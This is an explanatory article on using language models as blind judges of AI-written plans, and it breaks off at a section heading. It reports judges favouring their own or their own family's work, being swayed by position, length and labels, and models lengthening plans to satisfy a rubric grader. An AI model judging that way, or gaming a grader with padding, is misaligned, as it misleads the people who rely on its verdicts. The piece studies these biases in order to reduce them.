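# Blind cross-model judging of AI-generated plans: self-preference and the reliability of language models as evaluators

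## What blind cross-model review of plans involves

In blind cross-model review, several language models each write a plan for the same goal, and language models then judge all the plans without knowing which model wrote which. People use the verdicts to pick a plan or to compare the models that wrote the plans. The method's reliability depends on the judges, and most of what researchers know about model judges comes from studies of other material, such as chat answers, medical answers and code.

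In *AI’s Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues ran something close to this on eight research projects. One was about whether vector fields could have driven cosmic inflation, the very rapid expansion of the early universe. An expert supplied a title, a paragraph of background and a paragraph stating the goal. A student gave these to ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek with a fixed prompt and kept each model's first plan. Each plan had to fit on one page and have at most five steps, with a time for each.

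All three plans call for deriving the equations, solving them numerically, testing whether the solutions are stable and working out what a telescope would see. They differ more in the details. ChatGPT's steps add up to 20 months, Claude's to 15 and DeepSeek's to 12. A human expert's plan for the same project ran to between 12 and 16 weeks. ChatGPT's plan includes a fallback in case the solutions are unstable, and DeepSeek's names the software routine that would solve the equations.

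The researchers then removed the names, gave all the plans the same layout and sent them to two newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5, and to four human reviewers. Every reviewer scored every plan from 1 to 5 on clarity, methods, use of resources and feasibility.

An *author model* is a model that wrote a plan, and a *judge model* is one asked to score, compare or rank plans. In a full cross-model review, all three author models judge all three plans, which gives nine verdicts, including three by models on their own work. The physics study was not quite a full review, because none of the judges was a DeepSeek model and the Claude and ChatGPT judges were later versions than the authors. As a result, no model scored its own plan, though some scored plans from their own family.

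### Plans with and without an answer key

A plan is a text, written before work starts, that sets out the steps for reaching a stated goal, their order, and usually the time, tools or money they need. *PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists hypotheses, methods and experiments as the parts of a research plan.

A program can check some plans without relying on anyone's opinion. If a delivery driver must reach twelve addresses before noon and the planned route reaches only eleven, the plan fails. Among the routes that pass, the program can pick the shortest. It can also check a staff rota against hard limits on hours and rest. This works because somebody has written down every condition that counts in a form the program can test.

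Unlike a mathematical answer or a piece of code, a research plan "admits no automatic check", as Wang and colleagues put it. The same is true of a plan for a new housing policy. One reason is that many different plans could succeed, so a single plan that worked before can't serve as an answer key. The other is that the real test is to carry the plan out. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, call that the ideal evaluation but explain that it is rarely available. Experiments are slow and expensive, medicine has no simulator good enough to stand in for patients, and it would be wrong to try out flawed plans on real people. Even when somebody does carry out a plan, the rival plans remain untested.

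Most real plans have some parts that a script can check and others that require judgment. A script could count the steps in the inflation plans, check the word limit and add up the months. It could not tell whether 20 months is thorough or bloated for a problem that a human expert expected to finish in a summer. Model judges are worth using mainly for the parts that a script can't check, which make up nearly all of an open-ended plan.

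### How a language model acts as a judge

A general-purpose language model needs little more than a prompt to act as a judge. The prompt contains the goal, the plans under neutral labels such as A and B, a description of what makes a plan good, and the exact format for the verdict.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, published prompts for judging chat answers that show the pattern. One presents two answers side by side and instructs the model to act as an impartial judge and ignore the candidates' order, length and names. The model writes a short explanation, then a letter in brackets, A or B for the better answer or C for a tie. A second prompt has the model score one answer from 1 to 10. In a third version, the judge also gets a reference answer to compare against. The fixed format lets a script collect thousands of verdicts,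 and people can read the explanations.

Other studies ask the judge for several assessments at once. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), the judge sees eight medical answers in random order, scores each from 0 to 5 on five criteria, and then ranks all eight with no ties. Wang and colleagues show a judge three research plans and have it pick the best on overall quality and on five narrower criteria. The judge in *Idea2Plan* (2025) grades the five sections of a research plan in separate requests, because a whole plan can exceed the input limit, and then combines the scores. A judge that reads one section at a time seems likely to miss contradictions between sections.

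In a fresh session, the judge model has no memory of having written anything and receives only the text in the prompt. If it favours its own plan in a blind review, the cause must be the plan's quality or something in its wording or structure that the model rates highly.

Telling a judge to be fair does not make it fair, either. Zheng and colleagues tested this by having GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and showing judges the two answers in both orders. The prompt told the judges to disregard order, but GPT-4 gave the same verdict both ways in only 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. The test was hard because the answers were nearly interchangeable, but strong models' plans for the same goal can be nearly interchangeable too, as the inflation plans were.

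### Why people use model judges, and where

Researchers use models as judges mainly because expert review takes so much time. Goel and colleagues recruited 25 experts to compare two sets of machine-learning research plans. Three experts assessed the plans for each of 100 research goals, and at 45 minutes per assessment the work took 225 hours. The researchers could manage this only once, at the end of the project and in one field. They relied on Claude-4-Sonnet during development, and on a panel of three models for medicine and other sciences.

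Training increases the number of plans that need grading. Wang and colleagues train models by having them write eight candidate plans for each question and repeatedly grading every candidate against a list of criteria, a workload no group of experts could keep up with. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, add consistency to cost and scale as reasons for using models as judges. Consistency is a weaker argument than it sounds, because a judge can repeat the same mistake every time.

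Model judges now review plans mostly in research on plan-writing. In both Goel's and Wang's projects, the grader during training is usually a frozen copy of the model being trained. This is self-review, which is one reason to use other models in the final evaluation.

GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding assistant that runs in a terminal, uses a related method in which it can pass its plan to a critic before it writes any code. According to GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent*, the critic runs on a different model from the main one, looks for design flaws and sorts what it finds into blocking issues, non-blocking issues and suggestions. The main model then decides what to do about them. In May 2026, GitHub added a Claude critic for sessions that run on GPT models and paired Claude sessions with a GPT-5.5 critic (GitHub, 2026). GitHub argues that a model from another family is less likely to share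 the planning model's blind spots. However, the critic reviews only one plan, so its output cannot show which of several plans is best.

LLM Council, a small program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is closer to the full method, although it handles questions of any kind. According to VentureBeat, four models answer a question and then assess one another's answers with the names removed. Language Log's *LLM Council* quotes Karpathy's description, in which the models "review and rank each other's work" before a "Chairman" model writes the final response.

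Research funders restrict how reviewers use AI. Liu and colleagues note that the US National Institutes of Health prohibits reviewers from using generative AI to critique grant applications. The US National Science Foundation bars them from uploading proposals to tools it has not approved, and the European Research Council does not let them delegate their judgement.

### Three questions that need separate answers

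The verdicts show which plan the judges prefer. Whether a judge is biased towards its own work and whether the preferred plan is in fact better are separate questions, and the physics study shows how much the answers to all three can differ. The table gives the average scores, out of 5, that Liu and colleagues report for the AI-written plans across all eight projects.

| Author of the plans | Claude Opus 4.8 as judge | ChatGPT Pro 5.5 as judge | Four human reviewers |
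|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4.63 | 4.66 | 3.25 |
| Claude | 4.25 | 4.16 | 3.52 |
| DeepSeek | 4.53 | 4.41 | 3.74 |

Both model judges prefer ChatGPT's plans, though this result may not hold for other judges or prompts.

*Self-preference* means that a judge rates its own work higher than the quality of that work warrants, so a high score for its own work doesn't prove bias without a comparison. In the table, the ChatGPT and Claude judges both ranked ChatGPT's plans first, and the Claude judge ranked Claude's plans last of the three. Liu and colleagues found no sign that either judge favoured its own maker's models, but they could have missed a modest bias because they had only eight projects and scores varied by up to half a point from one project to the next.

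It is also unclear whether ChatGPT's plans were better. The four human reviewers ranked them last but often disagreed with one another, and nobody carried out the three plans to compare the results. Answering the question requires evidence from outside the panel of models, either from experts or from outcomes. On research plans, Goel and colleagues found only weak agreement between their three-model panel and the experts.

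These questions need separate answers. A judge that always picks its own plan may be right every time, and a judge can be inaccurate without preferring its own plans. To separate justified preference from bias, Chen and colleagues used mathematics, factual questions and code, where they could check which answers were right. Open-ended plans can't be checked in this way.

### The first evidence, from 2023

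Zheng and colleagues did much to make model judges respectable, and they were early to name the worry about self-preference. They wrote 80 two-part questions and collected answers from six models. Then 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which answers were better. Excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time on the first part of each question, and two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. With ties and inconsistent verdicts included, the figures were 66% and 63%, and guessing would give 33%.

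These numbers measure preferences between chat answers. Agreement rose from about 70% when the two models were closely matched to nearly 100% when one was much stronger. For a review of plans by several leading models, it would probably be nearer the lower figure. A judge can also agree with people's preferences and still be wrong. On ten mathematics questions, each judged with the answers shown in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. Giving it a reference answer cut that to 3, but an open-ended plan has none.

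Zheng and colleagues borrowed the term "self-enhancement bias" from social psychology for a judge's possible tendency to favour its own answers. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than human voters gave it, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher, while GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The judges also favoured some other models. The researchers concluded that their data were too limited, and the differences too small, to say whether the bias existed. They saw no easy way to run a controlled test, because rewriting an answer in another model's style may change its quality.

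Even an unproven bias towards a judge's own answers was reason enough to stop relying on one strong judge. *PRD* ("peer rank and discussion") borrowed peer assessment from education. Each model compares every pair of answers, and an algorithm combines all their preferences into one ranking. Larger studies have since examined whether models favour their own answers, which Zheng and colleagues left open. Ansari and colleagues had eight models judge one another blind on 620 questions from practising doctors, and all eight favoured their own answers. In a ranking of eight, a judge placed its own answer on average 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did.

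## Preparing the plans and hiding who wrote them

Hiding authorship starts before the models write anything, because plans that differ in length or layout are easy to tell apart. A careful blind review has six steps, most of which remove a clue to authorship that researchers have found in experiments.

1. Send every author model the same brief, with the same length limit and the same list of required parts. Models treat length as a clue to authorship. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, asked models to pick out their own code from pairs of solutions, and a model's accuracy closely tracked how often its own solution was the longer one.
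2. Put all the plans into one template, with the same headings, numbering and punctuation, and look for stray formatting. In the same study, a model called Codestral had left a leftover formatting marker in 79 of its 257 answers. GPT-5 recognised Codestral's code 72% of the time when the marker was there and 50% of the time, which is chance, when it wasn't.
3. Remove names and self-references, including company names, file names and document properties. Some clues are part of the content. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, found that Claude Fable 5.2 could name the writer of 80% of the academic peer reviews that cited the writer's own papers, and of 17% of the others. A plan that recommends its own maker's software could give its author away in the same manner. Whoever runs the review then has to choose between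 leaving the clue in and changing the plan.
4. Give the plans random labels and keep the key away from the judges. If a prompt lists the possible authors, shuffle that list separately. Barkhordar and Thapa once listed the names in the same order as the solutions, and most judges scored between 86% and 99% from the order alone.
5. Shuffle the plans again for each judge and each repetition. Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026), in *Agents-as-Peers*, had 12 models score one another's answers to 420 questions from 1 to 10, with the names hidden, in both a fixed and a shuffled order. The answer in the first fixed slot scored 0.39 points higher than it did after shuffling. The same model always held that slot, so position may not explain the whole gap.
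6. Open a fresh session for each judge. *Self-Attribution Bias* found that models rate their own earlier outputs more favourably than identical outputs that the prompt attributes to other models. A developer interface is safer than a chat app or coding tool, which may add information about the account. Desai and colleagues saw Claude Code quote the account holder's email address while it was working out who had written a text by that same person.

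### Label, style and choices

A plan's label, writing style and choices can each reveal who wrote it. The six steps hide the label and part of the style.

| Layer | What it looks like in a plan | What hides it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | A model's name, a file name, a mention of its maker | Removing names, random labels, fresh sessions | Nothing, if the search was thorough |
| Style | Punctuation, favourite phrases, sentence length, layout | A length limit and a template hide some of it, and rewriting hides more | Traces that a trained classifier can find |
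| Choices | Methods, order of steps, time allowed, fallbacks | Nothing, short of changing the plan | The whole layer |

Style alone is a strong clue to which model wrote a text. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier that picked the right source among five models for 97.1% of texts. Current models can often identify the source without being trained for the task. Desai and colleagues gave five of these models a set of stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models and asked which model had written each text, without listing candidates. The three most accurate named the right company for about 98% or more of the texts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. GPT-6.1 Sol managed only 59%, so judges differ a good deal in this ability. Plans in a fixed template may be harder to attribute than stories.

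The guessers could rarely name the exact model. Claude Fable 5.2 did so for one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. A current judge may therefore recognize that a plan comes from its own maker but not whether it or another model from the same maker wrote it, which makes self-preference hard to separate from family preference. The judge may also misidentify the family, as the best guessers did when they attributed to Claude nearly all texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

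Some of the habits that revealed which company's model wrote a text were trivial, such as the spaces Claude puts around dashes. Others matter in a plan. GPT models tended to flag gaps in the evidence, while Gemini models invented named sources in their news articles. A template can standardise the dashes, but removing the difference between an admitted gap and an invented source would hide information the judges need.

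A model's choices can still be recognisable after the wording has completely changed. Desai and colleagues also used stories that people had written in their own words from a model's ideas. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the ideas as AI-generated in 98% of these stories, Claude Opus 5.5 in 64% and Gemini 4 Argon in 30%.

### Rewriting every plan with a third model

A stronger way to hide style is to have another model, neither an author nor a judge, rewrite all the plans. Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, tested this on passages about financial risk written by seven models. A simple word-based classifier identified the right model for 98.7% of the original passages. Translating the passages into another language and back only lowered its accuracy to 96.7%. Paraphrasing by a different model lowered it to 53.1%, and rewriting in the style of company filings lowered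 it to 29.0%, still above the roughly 14% expected from guessing.

The rewritten text still contained clues that the classifier missed. When Armstrong trained another classifier on examples of rewritten text, it identified the source more than 99% of the time. General-purpose models can also still identify some writers after paraphrasing. Desai and colleagues report that paraphrasing private peer reviews written by humans cut the share of writers that two models could name from about 41% to 15%.

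Even a small rewrite can change a verdict. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) tested this on reading-comprehension questions with known answers, using cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and its rival's was right. When a third model replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms, the judges picked the right answer more often. Mistral Small, for example, picked it 34% of the time, up from 27%. Human raters saw no difference in quality between the original and reworded answers.

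Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove the stylistic difference altogether by having the judge paraphrase its rival's answer in its own style, but self-preference increased. They conclude that once the styles matched, the judge chose the answer it agreed with. A plan contains many decisions that a judge might agree with, and rewriting can't remove them without changing the plan's content.

With code, researchers can check that a rewrite hasn't changed the content. Barkhordar and Thapa used fixed rules to strip comments and rename variables, and every program passed or failed its tests as before. Before the clean-up, Claude Haiku chose its own solutions over DeepSeek's 75% of the time, while a neutral judge chose Haiku's 63% of the time. That gap disappeared after the clean-up, although a trained classifier could still identify the author of most of the cleaned code.

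Plans have no such tests, and a rewriter can easily damage them. If a rewriter replaced the named software routine in DeepSeek's inflation plan with "solve the equations numerically", or cut the fallback from ChatGPT's plan as clutter, it would change what the judges are supposed to assess. It might also repair a weak plan without anyone noticing.

Anyone who uses a rewriter should compare each plan's steps, figures, deadlines and conditions before and after, and have the judges score a sample of plans in both versions. If every judge's score for a plan changes, the rewriter has probably changed the plan's quality, but if the change is mainly in the score given by the model that wrote it, style is the more likely cause. Mahbub and Feng used this comparison and found that replacing words with synonyms affected judges much more when the altered answer was their own.

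### Judging choices without any writing

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoided the rewriting problem by showing the judges no model-written text. It used a pool of 200 ready-made story constraints, each a single sentence about an event, a character, a setting or a style. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each selected 20 constraints as the most useful for one story. Each model did this 30 times, producing 300 selections in total.

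The same ten models then judged all 300 selections blind, three times each. They scored each selection from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence, how far the constraints depended on one another, and whether the result would be a story worth telling. The researchers shuffled the order of the constraints and the criteria every time.

Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average score than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections highly. Two judges, Grok 4.3 and the smaller of two Qwen models, scored their own work clearly lower. To separate favouritism from quality, Chae and colleagues fitted this model to the scores:

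score = baseline + β × (1 if the selection is the judge's own, otherwise 0) + judge + selector + selection

The last three terms adjust for the judge's severity, the general quality of the selecting model's work and the quality of the individual selection. The self-preference coefficient β is the number of extra points a judge gives its own work after these adjustments. Across all ten judges, it was +0.181 points.

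Two of the judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, barely varied their scores. On every criterion, at least 81% of their ratings fell on two neighbouring numbers. Without them, the coefficient fell to +0.003 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to +0.06). A judge that gives almost everything a 6 will also give a 6 to its own weak selections, which can look like favouritism in a calculation like this one.

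Dropping judges can bias a result, so the researchers also ran an analysis that kept all ten and allowed the size of the effect to vary between them. The average was still +0.181, but the interval ran from −0.08 to +0.44, and the effect varied widely between judges. The safest interpretation is that the judges had no shared tendency to favour themselves, though individual judges may have rated their own plans too high or too low.

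The selections still contained clues to which model produced them. A simple nearest-neighbour classifier identified the right model 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. It correctly identified all 30 of GPT-5.5's selections but only 3 of Mistral's. The judges either could not use these clues or did not reward them.

This is encouraging for blind review, but plans differ from story constraints. Two selections by the same model shared only about 3 to 12 of their 20 constraints, depending on the model, so a judge's own earlier selection would contain many constraints it might not pick again. A model that consistently prefers one method for a research problem would agree with more of its own plan.

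### What happens when judges see a label

In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues tested the effect of the authorship label alone. For each judge, they found 40 pairs of selections that it had scored almost equally when blind, for a total of 400 pairs. Each pair contained one of the judge's own selections and one by another model. The judge then saw each selection alone twice, once described as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model", regardless of who had made it.

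The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points on the 7-point scale, and the effect was in the same direction for all ten judges. The true author made no measurable difference. Compared with their blind scores, six judges scored selections higher with the "own" label and lower with the "other" label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only gave higher scores with the "own" label, and GPT-5.5 only gave lower scores with the "other" label. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports similar results.

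A follow-up used research proposals, which are much closer to plans. The ten models wrote 90 proposals, Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote them all in one style, and the judges scored 85 matched pairs under both labels. On a 10-point scale, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points and novelty by 0.24, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. The effect was smaller and less uniform than on story constraints, but it could still change the order of plans with nearly equal scores.

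Real model names also let a model's reputation influence the judging. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude wrote blog posts on ten titles and judged them with no names, true names and two sets of false names. Gemini chose its own post as the best 45% of the time without names, 11% when the posts carried their true names, and 51% when its posts carried Claude's name. Claude chose its own post 60% of the time under its true name and 18% under Gemini's.

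Votes for the best post moved by up to 50 percentage points, while ratings on separate criteria moved by no more than 12. The sample of ten titles is small and the three models are now old, so the ranking of the names is probably out of date. Using a broader set of questions, Margalit and colleagues also found that showing names raised some models' scores and lowered others'.

Hiding names takes little effort and removes this distortion, but it doesn't necessarily remove self-preference. In the blog study, each of the three judges chose its own posts 45% to 50% of the time with names hidden, compared with 33% for an even split. Ansari and colleagues found that revealing names barely changed self-preference in medical answers.

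### Testing whether the blinding worked

The simplest way to check the blinding is to ask the judges who wrote each plan. They should guess only after all the scores are recorded, and in a new session, so that the question can't influence the scoring.

Suppose three models each write one plan for each of eight projects, and a judge guesses the author of each of the 24 plans separately. A judge guessing at random would get about 8 right, and 13 or more only about 3% of the time. A judge that gets 20 right can identify the authors despite the blinding.

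Asking "Did you write this?" needs more care because other models wrote most of the plans. In the same example, a judge that always answers no is right on 16 of the 24 plans, or 67%, without recognising anything. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of its own plans that the judge claims and the share of other models' plans that it disclaims. A judge that always answers no then scores 50%, the same as chance.

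When Barkhordar and Thapa showed five judges single pieces of code and asked whether they had written them, raw accuracy ranged from 38% to 67%, but balanced accuracy ranged only from 49% to 58%. GPT-5 never claimed authorship. Barkhordar and Thapa recommend reporting how often a judge claims authorship of its own work and of other models' work, along with the score of a crude rule such as always choosing the longer piece.

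Accuracy well below chance in guessing authorship is also a warning. When Barkhordar and Thapa asked GPT-5.3-Codex which of two programs Claude Opus 4.6 had written, it was right only 7.8% of the time. It could tell the two styles apart but swapped the names, perhaps because it associated Claude with more documentation. A wrong guess about the author can still bias a judge, so the full list of guesses is worth keeping.

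Older results on this test are a poor guide to current models. In Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), *Know Thyself*, ten models chose the author of a text from a list of ten and were right about 10% of the time, the rate expected by chance. For the set of longer texts, 97.7% of their guesses named GPT or Claude models. A year later, the best guessers in the study by Desai and colleagues were almost always right about the three largest companies. In one comparison, judges also correctly identified all 32 research plans as human or AI work.

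A correct guess about who wrote a plan does not prove that recognition affected the score. Mahbub and Feng found that judges were more likely to prefer a wrong answer when they recognised it as their own, but a judge may also identify a plan as its own because it rates the plan highly. This explanation is more likely if the judge also claims other models' best plans. Guesses at chance level do not rule out self-preference, since a judge might favour familiar wording or methods without being able to identify the author.

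## Choosing scores, pairs, rankings or rubrics

After hiding the names, whoever runs the review must decide how the judges will evaluate the plans. A judge can score each plan on its own, pick the better of two plans, rank all the plans, or answer a list of yes-or-no questions about each one.

| Format | What it measures | Calls per judge for n plans | Calls for 10 plans | Errors it invites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
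| Score for each plan alone | How good a plan seems on a fixed scale | n | 10 | Severity, bunched scores, ties |
| Choice between two plans, in both orders | Which of the two the judge prefers | n(n − 1) | 90 | Position effects, arbitrary choices between equals |
| Full ranking | The order of all the plans | 1, or n if every plan takes every position once | 1 or 10 | Position effects, no sign of how large the gaps are |
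| Yes-or-no criteria | How many stated requirements a plan meets | n, or n × k for k criteria asked one at a time | 10, or 100 with ten criteria | Missing criteria, credit for a bare mention |

### What goes wrong with each format

Separate scores take little compute, but they tend to bunch together. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) had GPT-4o-mini judge 232 conference submissions from their abstracts. They compared direct scores from 1 to 10 with Elo ratings, the chess system that updates ratings after each head-to-head result. Both methods ordered the papers about equally well, and their correlations with human scores were 0.42 and 0.41. But 97% of the direct scores fell between 6 and 8, and 87 papers tied for the top score. With a pass mark of 6, direct scoring rejected 4% of the papers that human reviewers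 had scored below 6, while Elo rejected 66%.

Most of that gap came from the judge's leniency. In a larger run on 11,513 papers, Huang and Zhou set each method's pass mark so that it rejected the same share of papers as the human reviewers did. Direct scoring then agreed with the humans slightly better than Elo did, with about a quarter as many model calls. Leniency doesn't matter when picking the best of several plans, but ties do. The judge's scores for the same paper also varied considerably between runs, so averaging several runs should help separate tied plans. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that, of three scales tested, models and humans agreed most closely on the one from 0 to 5.

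Pairwise choices avoid the bunching, but irrelevant features can sway them more easily. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), adding features that the judge liked but were unrelated to quality reversed about 35% of pairwise preferences and only 9% of preferences based on separate scores. The two formats can also contradict each other. *TrustJudge* (2025) describes answers that win a direct comparison despite a lower score. It also describes cycles in pairwise choices, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

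The number of pairs grows quickly as items are added, so large reviews often compare only some of them. Huang and Zhou's Elo ratings used about ten comparisons per paper. They also tried an eight-round Swiss tournament, which pairs papers with similar records, but its ranking had almost no correlation with the human scores (0.08). Three or four plans make only three or six pairs, so a review of that size can compare them all.

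A full ranking takes a single call, but the order of presentation can distort it badly. *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (2026) asked two older models to rank whole sets of texts at once. Depending on the task, Llama 70B ranked the first text presented last 13% to 39% of the time, and Qwen 72B did so 4% to 73% of the time. Rotating the plans so that each takes every position once balances the effect across them, but a ranking then needs as many calls as separate scores.

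Yes-or-no criteria leave the judge less room for interpretation. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), which covers research reports, dropping the "partly met" option raised agreement between models and humans by about 20 percentage points, though some of that gain comes from having fewer options to disagree about. *SLR-Eval* (2026) used software design specifications, which are much closer to plans. A single model judgement matched a human reviewer's on 89.9% of criteria, about as often as two human reviewers matched each other (89.6%). Those figures measure agreement only on whether a specification met the criteria, and a rubric can still leave out what matters most.

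The order of the criteria in a rubric can also affect rankings. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared rankings from a fixed rubric order with rankings from a balanced one and found that the top answer changed on 15% to 41% of prompts. This is a good reason to shuffle the criteria as well as the plans.

### Position effects and judging in both orders

Suppose a judge compares plans A and B 200 times. Plan A wins 70 of the 100 comparisons in which it comes first and 50 of the 100 in which it comes second, so its order-balanced win rate is 60%. If A had always come first, its win rate would have been 70%, and if it had always come second, the plans would have tied.

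The same numbers give the size of the position effect. Plan A won 70 times when shown first and plan B won 50 times when shown first, so the first plan shown won 120 of the 200 comparisons, or 60%. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) measure position bias as the distance of this share from one half, which is 0.10 in the example. For 21 judges of chat answers, they found values from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, with GPT-5.4 at 0.083.

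Repeating the same prompt does not reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave almost identical verdicts when they judged the same pairs again, yet both had a position bias above 0.10.

Newer judges seem much less sensitive to the order of the answers. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Swapping the two answers changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts, not counting changes that also happened when the researchers repeated the prompt unchanged. For two judges from 2024, the figures were 37 and 21.

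Those pairs came from datasets that labelled one answer as better, and closer pairs are harder to judge. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare near-paraphrase summaries of the same news article. When the judges had to pick a winner, they chose the same position in both orders for 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. *LLMAdBench* (2026) reports an average error of 31% after a swap, for eight judges comparing chat answers that contained advertising. The summary study used only older models as judges, so it is unclear how much of the later improvement is real and how much comes from easier pairs. Plans from leading models can be just as close, so it is unwise to judge them in only one order.

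The layout of the prompt also matters. Zarei and colleagues found that judges tended to prefer the summary next to the article in seven of eight combinations of judge and layout. In a review of plans, moving the goal from above the plans to below them could therefore change which plan benefits.

The standard remedy for order effects is to judge each pair in both orders and count a win only if the same plan wins twice. A split verdict becomes a tie. Zarei and colleagues also let the judges answer "equal" and had them reflect on each criterion before deciding. Together, these two changes cut the share of pairs with order-dependent verdicts by 44% to 65%.

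Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that verdicts that flip when the two texts swap order do less harm than they appear to, because most involve texts of similar quality. They had six small models compare school texts that teachers had already rated. Gemma-3-4B gave the same verdict in both orders for 22% of pairs, against 78% for GPT-5.4-nano, but the two models' overall rankings matched the teachers' almost equally well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69. This is more reassuring for someone separating good plans from bad ones than for someone choosing between the best two.

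### Turning pairwise results into one scale

The usual way to combine pairwise results is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each plan a strength θ. The chance that plan A beats plan B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_A − θ_B)))

Two plans of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning. Plan A's order-balanced win rate of 60% corresponds to a lead of ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. If plan B had the same lead over a plan C, the model would predict that A beats C about 69% of the time. With real results, a program finds the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most likely. This works even if some pairs were never compared, as long as a chain of comparisons connects all the plans.

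Balancing the order removes the advantage of either position, but it can make the gaps between plans look too small. In *OSCAR*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculated that for plans of nearly equal quality, the apparent gap is about 1 − D² times the true gap. D is the share of wins for the answer shown first minus the share for the answer shown second when the two are equally good. A judge that picks the first of two equal answers 90% of the time has a D of 0.8, so only about 36% of the true gap remains.

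They solve this by adding a term for position to the model, along with terms for length and for the judge's own model family. In the example with plans A and B, the position term only raises A's win rate from 60% to about 60.4%, but with strongly biased judges it can change the winner. On the chat answers that Zheng and colleagues published in 2023, adding the position term changed the top-ranked model from Claude-v1 to GPT-4, which human voters had also ranked first.

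### Length and the appearance of completeness

Length is a particular danger in judging plans because completeness does make a plan better. A fallback, a budget and a test for failure all improve a plan if they are worked out, but a plan can mention all three without saying anything useful about them, and nothing exposes the empty steps before the judge decides.

Goel and colleagues found in early experiments that training against a rubric made their model's plans much longer. They attribute this to longer plans being more likely to touch on more of the criteria, and to model judges tending to prefer longer texts anyway. They then set a strict length limit for the final plan, with a penalty for exceeding it, but didn't limit the model's reasoning beforehand.

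Measurements of length bias disagree, even for the same judge. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of their 21 judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), the same two models strongly preferred answers that the researchers had expanded (+0.40 and +0.44, where 0 means no preference), while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter version (−0.12). The most likely reason is that the answers Norman and colleagues used differed in many ways besides length, which could hide the effect. When the longer version was more complete, every judge in *Judging the Judges* preferred it at least 88% of the time.

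The newest judges may have the opposite bias. Lukassen and colleagues found that all five of their 2026 models penalized padding, and often preferred the worse answer when the better one was padded. That should discourage obvious filler, but plausible, underdeveloped steps in a plan don't look like filler. Older results from long documents are less encouraging. *MMReview* (2025) reports that models gave higher scores to longer academic papers, while human reviewers did not.

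Statistics can't fully correct for this afterwards. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that comparisons between a fixed set of texts reveal only the sum of a text's quality and any bonus the judge gives it for being elaborate. If plan A is both longer and better liked than plan B, no number of verdicts on the two can reveal how much of A's lead comes from its length.

It is therefore better to control length before judging starts, and asking for a certain length isn't enough. When Zarei and colleagues asked four models for summaries of a set length, the share of first drafts within 10% of the target ranged from 7% for GLM-4.5-Air to 60% for GPT-OSS-120b. They then had a program count the words and send each draft back with the numbers until it fitted, which worked for all but 4 of 800 summaries. This reduced the longer summary's share of wins from about 74% to about 57% of the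 comparisons that had a winner.

A plan can fit many superficial steps within a word limit, so the criteria need to require substance. The criterion "Names the result that would show the method has failed, and says what happens then" is harder to satisfy with a passing mention than "addresses risks". Goel and colleagues built this requirement into the grading. For each criterion, the judge checks the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, such as being specific, having no overlooked flaws and being efficient in cost and effort, and lists any that it violates. The plan gets credit for that criterion only if the list is empty. In their early experiments, this gave better-grounded scores than asking the judge directly for a yes, a no or a number.

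Another check is to add a few empty steps to one plan and have the judges score both versions. If the padded version scores higher, the judges are rewarding the appearance of completeness.

### Whether yes-or-no criteria remove self-preference

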